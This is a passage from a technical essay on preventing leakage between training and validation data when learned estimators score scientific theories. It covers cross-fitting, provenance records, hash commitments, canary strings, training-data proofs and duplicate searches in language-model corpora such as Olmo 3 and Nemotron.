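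As a result, no network ever scored a simulated event from its own training set. ATLAS did this because the ratios for rare events would otherwise be overconfident. Where events are sparse, a large network can memorise which process a lone event belongs to. If the network's output for that event rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the ratio goes from 4 to 99, which adds 3.2 nats to the event's log likelihood ratio. Such errors could affect the final result because ATLAS used simulated events and their estimated ratios to construct its confidence intervals.

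The ten-set rule applies only to simulated events. No network was trained on the real collisions, so any of the ensembles could score them. Real data could still have influenced the simulators, which physicists adjust to match earlier measurements, and cross-fitting on simulated events does not remove that influence.

A companion paper, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2025), describes the method in more detail. It also uses ten sets, but each network trains on a bootstrapped sample, in which some events count several times and others not at all. The differences between the networks help show how much the result depends on the finite number of simulated events. Its ensembles had 500 networks, and training took about 4,000 hours of GPU time.

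With the learned likelihoods, the evidence for the off-shell signal in this type of decay was 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 in an earlier analysis of the same collisions. The improvement came from using all 14 measurements without sorting events into bins. Cross-fitting made the estimates more trustworthy but did not add sensitivity.

The separation was not quite complete by the definitions used here. ATLAS chose the size of the networks and other settings partly by how well the ratios did in tests on simulated samples, so those samples were also used for tuning. The effect was probably small, because there were only a few settings and up to 2.4 million events per process.

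### Cross-fitting the laboratory's data

The laboratory can use the same method on the 320 experiments outside its validation set. It divides them into ten sets of 32 and trains ten estimators, each on the 288 experiments outside one set. Any records used to tune an estimator must come from its own 288 experiments. Each of the 8,000 records then gets a score from an estimator that was not trained on its experiment. For ranking theories, those 8,000 records are equivalent to about 976 independent ones, with a standard error of 0.032 nats. The fixed division left only 80 experiments for ranking, with a standard error of 0.064 nats, and only 200 for training the estimator.

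The calculation is approximate because any two of the ten estimators share eight of their nine training sets, so some of their errors will be the same. The average score also describes ten slightly different estimators, not the single one that the laboratory may later use. Training ten estimators takes about ten times as much computation as training one. For an estimator built on a large language model, it may be practical to cross-fit only the fine-tuning stage, which works if pretraining excluded all the laboratory's records.

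Cross-fitting cannot replace the final check. In the example of the 25 lucky cultures, 20 of which survived, suppose theory C gets each culture's probability from an estimator trained on the other 24, and the estimator again follows the data closely. For a culture that survived, 19 of the other 24 did too, so the estimated probability of survival is 0.79. For a culture that died, it is 20 out of 24, or 0.83. C's total score is then −13.6 nats, compared with −12.5 when the estimator trained on all 25, while theory D still scores −14.8. Cross-fitting reduces C's undeserved lead from 2.3 nats to 1.2 but does not eliminate it, because the estimator for each culture is still trained on other records from the same lucky sample.

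If the theory generator has seen all 320 experiments, it could have designed the theory to fit their outcomes, even if no estimator scores a record it was trained on. The laboratory could repeat the whole search ten times, leaving out a different set each time. But this might produce ten different theories, and the average score would then measure how well the search works rather than how good any one theory is. To judge a single theory, the laboratory still needs the 80 experiments that neither the generator nor any estimator has seen.

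### Simulated records

An estimator that trains on simulated records may not need a fixed split between training and validation data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents software for training such networks, gives an example with 50 rounds of 200 batches and 64 simulations per batch. The network trains on each of these 640,000 simulations only once, so it has little chance to memorise any of them, and its score on each new batch, taken before the weights are updated, is a test on unseen data. The drawback is that the simulator has to run throughout training.

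In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) consider the usual division between training and validation data less meaningful when every training batch is new. They still recommend tracking several signs of progress, such as whether the network's stated uncertainties are accurate.

Many simulators are too slow for this. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that a developer can instead generate a large bank of simulations once and use it to train many networks. Training then reuses the same records, and a network can memorise them just as it can memorise real ones. For a fixed bank, Li, Vehtari and colleagues strongly recommend a held-out set, both to detect overfitting and to choose among versions of the network. One of their examples used 10,000 simulations for training, 1,000 for validation and another 200 for diagnostic tests.

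If the simulator generates 25 cultures that share an artificial incubator, all 25 should go in the same set. If the bank contains many records for each theory, the developer should hold out whole theories as well, because the estimator will have to score theories that were not in its training set. It may predict new records accurately for 1,000 familiar theories but poorly for a new one.

Held-out simulations test whether the estimator has learned what the simulator does, but the 80 real experiments are still needed to test whether the simulator describes real cell cultures.

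### Does holding data out waste evidence?

A Bayesian may object to all of this. Bayes' rule uses everything that has been observed, and a posterior based on 320 experiments ignores a fifth of the laboratory's evidence. If the theories were fixed in advance and their likelihoods were exact, the objection would be right. The likelihood of the whole dataset can be written as a series of predictions:

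log P(data | θ) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, θ), summed over all records i

Each record contributes the log of the probability that the theory assigned to it using only the earlier records. An outcome therefore can't inflate the theory's score by informing its own prediction, and a separate validation set would add no protection against this kind of error.

The argument fails when a learned estimator is trained on record xᵢ and then used to compute the probability of xᵢ, because the record counts twice. Leaving xᵢ out of training removes the extra count without losing any evidence about the theory, as long as xᵢ still enters the likelihood once.

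The laboratory can therefore keep the validation records out of the estimator's training and still use them to update its beliefs about the theories. After the check, it adds the log likelihoods of the 80 validation experiments to the cross-fitted log likelihoods of the other 320. If one theory leads by 40 nats on the 320 and trails by 6 on the 80, its overall lead is 34 nats. The posterior then uses all 400 experiments, each scored by an estimator that was not trained on it. However, if including the 80 changes which theory the laboratory prefers, those experiments have helped to select the new winner and can no longer provide an independent check of it.

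The estimator has still learned from only 320 of the 400 experiments. The laboratory can train it once more on all 400 with the same settings, which is called a final refit. A refit usually helps only a little. In the regression with 200 coefficients, going from 800 to 1,000 training records would lower the expected squared error on fresh responses from 1.25 to 1.20. It could help more with conditions that occur in only a few experiments, such as an unusual dose.

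The refit makes later checks harder. The validation score was measured with the old weights, so the refitted estimator goes into use unchecked. It will probably be better, but training also depends on chance, and in the drug-design experiments even a different random seed changed the scores. The refit also trains on the 80 validation experiments, so the new estimator cannot score them in a check of this theory or any later one. The laboratory can keep the old weights for such checks, but then the estimator it checks theories with will not be the one it uses. Otherwise it has to run new experiments, and will again need 80 of them for a standard error of 0.064 nats. If it expects to check more theories soon, it may be better to postpone the refit until those experiments are finished.

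## Recording where each record came from and what was made from it

A year after the laboratory reserves its 80 validation experiments, their results may have spread into reports, simulator settings and practice problems, and engineers may have retrained the estimator several times. Before each check, the developer has to know whether the current version of the estimator was trained on a given validation record or anything made from it. The developer can find this out from a provenance record, which is an entry listing where a record came from, what people or programs derived from it and which models were trained on it.

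### What the entry contains

The table shows a possible entry for one culture in experiment 317, which belongs to the validation set.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Culture 317-09 | Tells this culture apart from others with the same dose and outcome |
| Content hash | 64 hexadecimal digits | Reveals exact copies and later edits |
| Source and date | Incubator 4, outcome first known on 12 March 2026 | Shows which outside models could have trained on the outcome |
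| Parents | None, because it is a direct measurement | Connects derived material to the original measurements |
| Split | Validation, assigned on 1 June 2026 | Determines who may use it, and for what |
| Models | None | Lists every model trained on the record or its descendants |

A content hash is a number computed from a file's contents and used to identify the file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same number.

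The laboratory needs both the identifier and the hash. If it uses 20 doses and each record contains only a dose and one of two outcomes, 10,000 records can have at most 40 different contents, so thousands of separate cultures would look like copies if the laboratory compared only hashes. It still needs the hash to detect a file that somebody saved under a new name or an outcome that somebody changed. The hash also changes if a program writes 0.5 as 0.50, so the laboratory should convert every record to a fixed format before hashing it.

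Each training run can save the hashes of its input files, tuning data and starting weights, so that a program can find every run that used a given record. Staff shouldn't have to fill in the list of models by hand.

### The inheritance rule

Anything derived from a validation record counts as validation data, so the developer may not train on it. This applies to summaries, paraphrases, synthetic examples, model outputs and fitted parameters. To apply the rule, the laboratory keeps a list of origins for every artefact, meaning any file, number or model that somebody makes:

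origins(artefact) = all the origins of all its parents

The origin of a direct measurement is its own experiment. The list contains experiments instead of single cultures because cultures from one experiment share an incubator. The rule then takes four steps:

1. Whoever creates an artefact records everything that went into it as a parent, including any model that helped to write it.
2. A program combines the parents' origins.
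3. If the combined list includes a validation experiment, the program labels the artefact as validation data, and the training software rejects it.
4. A trained model is an artefact too. Its origins are those of its training data, tuning data and starting weights, and everything it writes inherits them.

Suppose a monthly report covers experiments 311 to 320, of which 314 and 317 are in the validation set. A staff member uses the survival rates in the report to estimate how often incubators run warm, and enters that estimate in the simulator.

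| Artefact | Parents | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 culture records of experiment 317 | None | 317 |
| The monthly report | Culture records of ten experiments | 311–320 |
| A simulator constant: incubators run warm 22 per cent of the time | The monthly report | 311–320 |
| 50,000 simulated cultures | The simulator and its constant | 311–320 |

The simulated cultures contain no measurement from experiment 317, and a search for copied text would not connect them to it. The rule still bars the developer from training on them. To produce cultures the developer can train on, the laboratory can rewrite the report without experiments 314 and 317, estimate the constant again and rerun the simulator.

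If nobody notices the leak until the estimator has trained on the simulated cultures, the list of origins shows which experiments are affected. The estimator must not score experiments 314 and 317, but the other 78 are still usable and give a standard error of 0.065 nats instead of 0.064. Without the list, the laboratory might know that something had leaked but not what, and it would have to doubt all 80.

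The rule ignores how much influence a record had, so it is sometimes stricter than necessary. For example, one simulator constant based on ten experiments would usually inflate the score by less than a nat. A laboratory could reasonably tolerate that, but it should log each exception with an estimate of its effect on the score, because small effects add up.

A missing parent is a more serious problem, because everything below it in the chain looks clean. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured a similar failure in 714 public machine-learning pipelines that used Data Version Control. This tool reruns a step, and every later step that depends on it, when one of the step's declared inputs changes. They replayed 38,083 changes and found that in 31 per cent of the pipelines, the tool would at some point have reused an old result after the code or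 settings behind it had changed, because nobody had declared them as inputs.

When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically detected the files that each program imports and added them to its declared inputs, the share of changes with an outdated result fell from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent. Digital signatures did not help, because a signature is still valid on a record with a missing input. They caution that public repositories are not a sample of industrial ones. Even so, a laboratory would probably do better to log every file its programs open than to rely on staff to list them.

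### Publishing a hash of the validation set

The laboratory can edit its own provenance records, so outsiders have to trust that it hasn't. A hash commitment removes part of that need for trust. Before training, the laboratory writes the 2,000 validation records to a file V, draws a random 256-bit number s and publishes

c = SHA-256(s ‖ V)

where ‖ means that the file follows the number. It keeps s and V secret until after the check. Then it releases both, and anyone can recompute c.

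The random number s keeps an outsider from working out the results from each experiment's published hash. Without it, an outsider who knew the format and the doses could use an ordinary computer to hash all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations of live and dead among the 25 cultures within minutes and find the one that matches. Including s means the outsider must also guess a 256-bit number.

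If the laboratory may later want to reveal one experiment and keep the other 79 secret, it can use a Merkle tree. It hashes each experiment's records with a separate random number, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. To reveal experiment 317, it releases that experiment's records and random number, along with the other hashes needed to recompute the published one, of which there are at most seven.

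A matching hash proves that the laboratory had fixed these exact records by the date of publication, provided the date comes from a source the laboratory cannot alter, so the laboratory cannot since then have dropped experiments on which the theory it favours did badly.

The hash doesn't prove that the laboratory kept V out of training, because the laboratory could publish c and then train on V. It also doesn't prove that the measurements are genuine. A dishonest laboratory could commit to twenty different validation sets and reveal only the one that best supported its theory, so readers need to know how many commitments it made.

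The laboratory can also commit to its list of training files. After it releases both lists and their provenance records, an auditor can confirm that the files on the two lists have no origins in common. This shows that the declared training data were clean, but not that the laboratory used only those data.

### Canary strings

If the laboratory publishes its validation records, it also has to help other developers avoid training on them. One method is to put a canary string, a long random code, in every file of a test set so that developers can search for those files and filter them out. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests from 2022. Many later tests reused the BIG-bench code so that one filter would exclude them all.

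A model that can reproduce a canary string has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. According to the post, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are among the models that can. This doesn't prove that they trained on the tests, because blog posts about the tests contain the string too. Failing to reproduce the string doesn't rule out training on the tests either, because text that a model cannot recite may still affect its probabilities.

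Canary strings also depend on developers' cooperation. Google searches its training data for the text of the test questions instead of filtering by canary string. The post describes this as the weaker method, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that text search is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. The two filters miss different documents, so it makes sense to use both, which the commenter would also prefer. Neither is likely to catch a summary of experiment 317 in somebody else's words.

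### Source labels in the Scientist AI

The Scientist AI design already attaches some provenance to its training data through contextualization, which rewrites each claim as a statement about who made it. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, "Newton has an apple" becomes "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", which can be true even if Newton had no apple.

In the mid-2026 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues distinguish communication acts from factual observations. A communication act records that somebody said something and must include the source, venue and time. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement, and its definition does not require those labels. The laboratory's culture records would be factual observations. The design therefore requires less provenance for the records that matter most in a validation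 check, although a statement can include its own date.

Contextualization is meant to help the Predictor judge claims, which doesn't require hashes, parents, splits or lists of models. If a language model wrote the monthly report, the contextualized record would correctly state that this model made certain claims about survival in June 2026, but it would not connect those claims to experiment 317. The program that does the rewriting would also need its own entry. Bengio and colleagues specify only what that program must achieve, and if it were a language model trained on the validation results, the text it writes could contain information about them.

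Adding the missing fields would not conflict with the rest of the design. The developer could keep them in a separate file, so that the Predictor never trains on them.

### Tools for keeping and checking records

The closest thing to a standard provenance record is Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines fields for identifiers, SHA-256 hashes, labels for training, validation and test splits, and links from a dataset to the datasets it was derived from. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, also supports recording provenance for individual values.

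Croissant's hashes are optional and cover whole files. For a dataset that is still growing, MLCommons advises against hashing any file that will change, so the laboratory should give each experiment its own file and hash it when the experiment ends. Croissant describes datasets, so the laboratory would have to add its own list of trained models.

The format is widely used. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions when it announced version 1.1. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires one with every submission to its dataset tracks. However, people usually create these descriptions by uploading their data to a public platform, which would expose a secret validation set. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a program that creates the descriptions on the user's own computer.

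Other tools protect records from tampering. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, published a format for signing models, which lets a recipient verify who released a model and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not cover the model's history. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that signs a record of each step from the dataset to the finished model and uses protected hardware to make tampering detectable. They tested it on the fine-tuning of two existing text models. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against treating signed records as proof that a system meets a requirement. In the laboratory's case, an authentic list of training files could still include experiment 317.

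When the records are incomplete, a developer can search the training data directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) is a tool for the OLMo models that finds, within seconds, word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data of several trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of another family of open models scanned all their training data for questions from 208 tests, logged the file and line of each match, and removed the matching documents for the 18 tests on which they report results. At most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any part of the data had matches. The search could not find paraphrased or translated questions, which a complete list of origins would also cover.

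### Proving what a model was trained on

An outsider may not want to rely on the developer's records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use "proof of training data" to mean any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that certain data produced a certain set of weights. A model temporarily fits its most recent training examples unusually well, and one of their methods uses this to help the verifier confirm that a claimed example was used in training.

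A validation check requires proof that certain data were *not* used. A model's good fit to the declared training examples cannot rule out that it also trained on undeclared ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proving that a model had not trained on a given sample as future research.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that can do this under certain conditions. At each training step, the system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, and adds them to a signed chain that can't be edited later without detection. It also repeats a random sample of the steps to check that training on the declared data turns the earlier weights into the later ones. A verifier can then search the recorded data for any piece of text. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training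 time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

In these tests, the software repeated 1 per cent of the steps, which is enough to catch sustained cheating but could miss a brief leak. Suppose a trainer secretly uses the laboratory's 2,000 validation records in 32 steps of about 64 records each. If the software picks steps independently, the chance that it repeats none of the 32 is 0.99³², or 72 per cent. Repeating 10 per cent of the steps would reduce this to about 3 per cent but require more computation.

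The system's hashes also identify only exact text, so a paraphrase of a validation record would not match. The verifier needs the initial weights, and if those came from an existing model, the proof covers only the later training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) noted the same gap in an earlier method, where a developer could train on private data before starting the official record.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle keep the data and the weights secret as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a computation on them, which could be a search for a validation record. Liu and Sharma consider most zero-knowledge methods too slow to be practical, and cite one that takes just under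 a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take less than three hours, so the method might already be practical for a small estimator.

### Base models with undisclosed training data

A laboratory that builds its estimator on a commercial language model with undisclosed training data cannot use any of these proofs. It can document its own fine-tuning, so it can still claim that no validation record entered at that stage. For the base model, it has only the developer's general statements. For example, Anthropic states in its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that the training mix may include data from feedback and bug reports, and data that users have allowed it to train on.

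Developers cannot always tell which test data leaked into training. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls removing test data "not an exact science". The model scored 99.8 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and Anthropic is concerned that leakage may have inflated the score.

Testing the model from outside is unlikely to show whether it trained on validation data. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether it trained on a particular record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concludes from earlier research that this method can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a record was used, particularly for large models. The laboratory therefore has to support its claim with the history of its own records.

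The most reliable evidence that a model did not see an outcome in training is that the outcome is newer than the model. The release date of the exact version is a safer guide to the model's age than the announced data cutoff, because later stages of training may use newer material. Providers can also replace a hosted model without telling customers, a risk that Sharif lists in an Internet-Draft (a proposal that has not become a standard). The laboratory should record the version with every score and treat the outcomes as potentially exposed if it cannot confirm the version.

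Older outcomes can also be clean if they never left the laboratory. To claim this, the laboratory has to account for talks, shared drives and any results that staff pasted into a chatbot. About ten of the 50 experiments it published in 2024 would be among the 80 in the validation set. If the base model dates from 2025, the laboratory can exclude those ten and use the other 70, which raises the standard error only from 0.064 to 0.068 nats.

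If the laboratory had published all 400 experiments, or could not establish who had seen them, it would need either validation data newer than the base model or a different base model with known training data or an early enough cutoff. The developer of a closed model could also let outsiders check for the experiments without releasing its training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes Data Portraits, compact indexes of training data in which outsiders can look up a piece of text. These also work by matching text, so they would not reveal whether the training data included a summary of the results.

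Scoring a clean validation set with a hosted model sends the records to the provider, so they may end up in the training data of later models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a possible solution, in which a Gemini Flash Lite model is evaluated on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographically protected environment. This keeps the questions from being used to improve later models, but it cannot show what the current model has already trained on.

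## Searching the training data and the trained model for overlap

Provenance records reveal overlap only if somebody logged every step. A developer who has the training data can also search it for the validation records. Without access to the data, a developer can only test how the trained model behaves, which gives much weaker evidence.

### Matching the text

The simplest search is to look up each validation record's hash in a list of training hashes. This is fast even for billions of records, but it misses a copy that differs by one character. Separate cultures can have the same hash, so the laboratory should compare whole experiments, which rarely match by chance on all 25 doses and outcomes.

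Even a search for exact copies is worthwhile if it covers every stage of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in the reinforcement learning data of the open model Olmo 3. The developers had concentrated their own search on an earlier stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They have since corrected the error.

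To find a copy inside a longer document, developers look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens:

1. Strip capitals, punctuation and any template wording from all the texts.
2. Put every n-gram of the validation records in an index.
3. Go through each training document and look up its n-grams in the index.
4. Extend each match in both directions, and flag the document if the shared text covers enough of the validation record.

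A 20-word record contains 13 sequences of eight words. Replacing the seventh and fourteenth words changes all 13, so an 8-gram search no longer finds the record. Searching for shorter sequences finds more edited records but also produces accidental matches, so developers have several ways to ignore stock phrases. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a match counts only if the sequence occurs fewer than 10 times in the corpus. The filter in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) skips sequences that occur more than 10,000 times, although the researchers saw matches shift from test content to common phrases at around 300 occurrences.

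MinHash finds documents that are similar as a whole. It treats each document as a set of short sequences, say of five words, and estimates the Jaccard similarity J of two sets, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two sets combined. A program applies, for example, 128 hash functions to each set and keeps the smallest value from each function. For each function, the smallest value across both sets is equally likely to come from any of the distinct sequences, and the two documents' smallest values match only if both documents contain that sequence. The probability of a match is therefore J, and the fraction of the 128 values that match estimates J.

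To avoid comparing every pair of documents, the program divides the 128 values into 16 bands of eight and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band:

P(compared) = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶

This probability is 95 per cent for J = 0.8 but only 6 per cent for J = 0.5. MinHash is good at finding lightly edited copies of about the same length, but bad at finding a 50-word record inside a 1,000-word report, because the two share only 46 of 996 sequences and J is below 0.05. An n-gram search would find that copy.

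### Matching the meaning

None of these methods can find a semantic duplicate, a training record with the same content in different words or form. For that, developers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

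The cosine similarity of two text vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The developer retrieves the training passages most similar to each validation record and has a language model decide whether each passage and record have the same content. This check is necessary because texts on the same topic also get similar vectors. "Dose 0.5, survived" and "dose 0.5, died" may be closer to each other than either is to its own paraphrase.

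The procedures differ mainly in their thresholds. *IronLLM* (2026) describes sending pairs with a similarity above 0.8 to a judge and then to people. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact copies and 8-grams, followed by an embedding search limited to similarities between 0.75 and 0.95. The upper limit makes sense only if exact matching has already caught anything closer. That is a risky assumption for short laboratory records, in which one changed digit defeats an exact match and may leave no 8-gram intact.

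*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) points out that an embedding filter is itself a dependency, because it determines which data the developer keeps. If the validation set is secret, both the embedding model and the judge should run on the laboratory's own computers, because a hosted judge would receive every secret record.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most thorough published search of this kind. They embedded a 1 per cent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The embedding took two days on eight H100 processors. They then searched the text for duplicates of problems from four tests, including MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (harder competition problems).

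For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers found the most similar 0.1 per cent of passages in each of five training datasets. They gave either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these to a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge caught at least 96 per cent of the pairs they considered equivalent or exact, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates. But when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30 per cent of the pairs for CodeForces and 17 per cent for MBPP.

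The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. The closest passage was a duplicate for only 28 per cent of the CodeForces problems, so checking that passage alone would have missed most of the duplicates. Similarity scores alone did not reliably identify duplicates. Almost no pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60 to 85 per cent of pairs scoring above 0.8 were.

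The researchers then ran several standard filters on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table gives the percentage of pairs each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-gram overlap, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash (J of at least 0.8) with 13-grams | 0.09 | 0.00 |
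| All methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The filters may do somewhat better on raw data. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered part of its data, which would have removed the duplicates that are easiest to find before the count.

The definition of a duplicate was also broad, covering any training problem whose solution would be enough to solve the test problem. In 63 per cent of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. The laboratory equivalent is closer to knowing a law of nature than to having seen a particular result. Restatements and same-language paraphrases made up about 25 per cent of the pairs. Even if the best filter caught only pairs of these two kinds, it found only about a quarter of the restatements and paraphrases.

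### Gains on records that were never duplicated

To find out whether semantic duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a test. They measured its accuracy on both this "seen" half and the "unseen" half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data.

| Test and training data | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 |
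| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, rewritten problems and solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The MuSR problems used here are murder mysteries, 125 in each half, and scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. But on ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates either barely changed scores or lowered them. Training on passages similar to the test problems but not duplicates of them brought no substantial gain on any of the three tests, so a developer has little reason to delete everything on the same topic.

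This seems to contradict the copy-count experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the advantage from exact copies disappeared once the problems were reworded. But their small models were trained on copies mixed into ordinary pretraining text and mostly memorised them. Olmo 3 was larger and already trained, and it learned from step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the gain from exact copies on MuSR fell from about 21 points to 16. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to reason through this kind of problem, which also helps with problems that have no duplicate.

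The researchers also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and mixed duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. In all three models, accuracy on the unseen half ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap arose because the clean model got worse late in training. The rate may be too high for most tests, since MBPP exercises are simple and common, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

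Whether a gain on unseen records is an error depends on what the check is for. The laboratory deliberately trains its estimator on 320 experiments of the same kind as the 80 in the validation set. If this makes the estimator better at predicting all such experiments, the improvement is real. The score becomes misleading when someone takes it as evidence about other laboratories or compounds. In the MuSR experiments, accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed flat. This suggests that the gain was narrow, although Olmo 3 scored near chance on that test anyway. In the MBPP experiments, semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on a second programming test from 55 to 67 per cent.

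### K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3.5

The developers of two groups of open models from late 2026 searched their training data very differently. *K2-Horizon* matched text only, but scanned its whole training corpus. It split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, and looked for sequences of eight tokens that also appeared in the training documents. After extending a match, it scored the overlap, giving more weight to rare sequences and requiring a closer match for short items. It removed every document that scored at least 0.85.

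At the time of their report, this had removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, with another 8,462 documents still to be removed. About 87 per cent of the matches scored 0.95 or more and were nearly exact copies, as one would expect from a search that cannot find paraphrases or translations. A low count from such a search is weak evidence of clean data. An n-gram search in *FLUX* (2026) flagged only 243 of about 62 million documents, but Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that many semantic duplicates could remain in a corpus that passes this test.

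NVIDIA searched only the post-training data of Nemotron 3.5. Its program compared each sample with the questions from 30 tests, using sequences of 8 and 13 words to find similar wording and embeddings of short overlapping passages to find similar meaning. It shortlisted at most 24 candidates per question and sent those above a similarity threshold to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave each one a label, such as paraphrase or answer leakage, and a severity rating from 0 to 4. NVIDIA removed samples that had a label that indicated contamination and a rating of at least 3.

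This removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the data, which matched 1,808 test questions. Some of the removed samples were problems from the mathematics test MATH-500, translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a number derived from the original answer. A search for shared sequences would have missed them.

NVIDIA also measured how much its method misses, which few developers do. It rewrote the questions of two tests in 13 ways and mixed the results with similar but unrelated questions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, shared sequences alone found 26 per cent of the rewritten questions, embeddings alone 61 per cent, and the judge 88 per cent. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions across both tests. With all three signals combined, the share found depended on the kind of change:

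| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | GPQA Diamond, science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 93 |
| Translation | 95 | 79 |
| More abstract wording | 74 | 65 |
| Missing words | 67 | 55 |

The laboratory should probably expect results closer to the lower rows, because a monthly report that condenses ten experiments is more like an abstraction than a paraphrase. NVIDIA warns that a duplicate left off the shortlist never reaches the judge. This could matter for common exercises, since Spiesberger and colleagues found tens of duplicates, and up to about a hundred, for a typical MBPP problem. The test probably understates this loss. It had 49 versions of each question, more than twice the number of candidates allowed, so the limit cannot have applied to the test as a whole.

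NVIDIA's program also compares only the problem statements, so it cannot detect a leak through the answers alone. This may be acceptable for test questions, but the laboratory is mainly concerned with the outcomes and would have to include them in its search.

### The cost of missed duplicates

Suppose that 100 of the laboratory's 2,000 validation records each have one semantic duplicate in the training set. The laboratory runs a filter that finds 6.5 per cent of them, like the best single filter on CodeForces, and removes those duplicates. On average, 93.5 records still have a duplicate. If each of these leaks adds 2 nats to the record's log score, the mean rises by

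93.5 × 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.094 nats

This is more than the standard error of 0.064 nats that the laboratory got from holding out 80 experiments. Over the whole validation set it comes to 187 nats, enough to cancel the penalty for about 270 extra bits of length. (A leak can add 2 nats only if the record was hard to predict, for example because it contains several measurements. A bare survival with a true probability of 0.7 could gain at most 0.36.)

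A filter that found 88 per cent of the duplicates would leave an excess of only 0.012 nats. To keep the excess below a quarter of the standard error, the laboratory would need to find at least 84 of the 100 duplicates. It can estimate its filter's success rate as NVIDIA did, by rewriting some training records whose location it knows and counting how many the filter finds.

### Testing a model whose data are closed

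The simplest form of membership inference flags a record as training data if the model gives it an unusually high probability. Easy records also get high probabilities, so later versions adjust for this, for instance by comparing the log score with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random training record a higher membership score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared methods that need no access to a model's weights and found an AUC of about 0.5 for every method on several large models.

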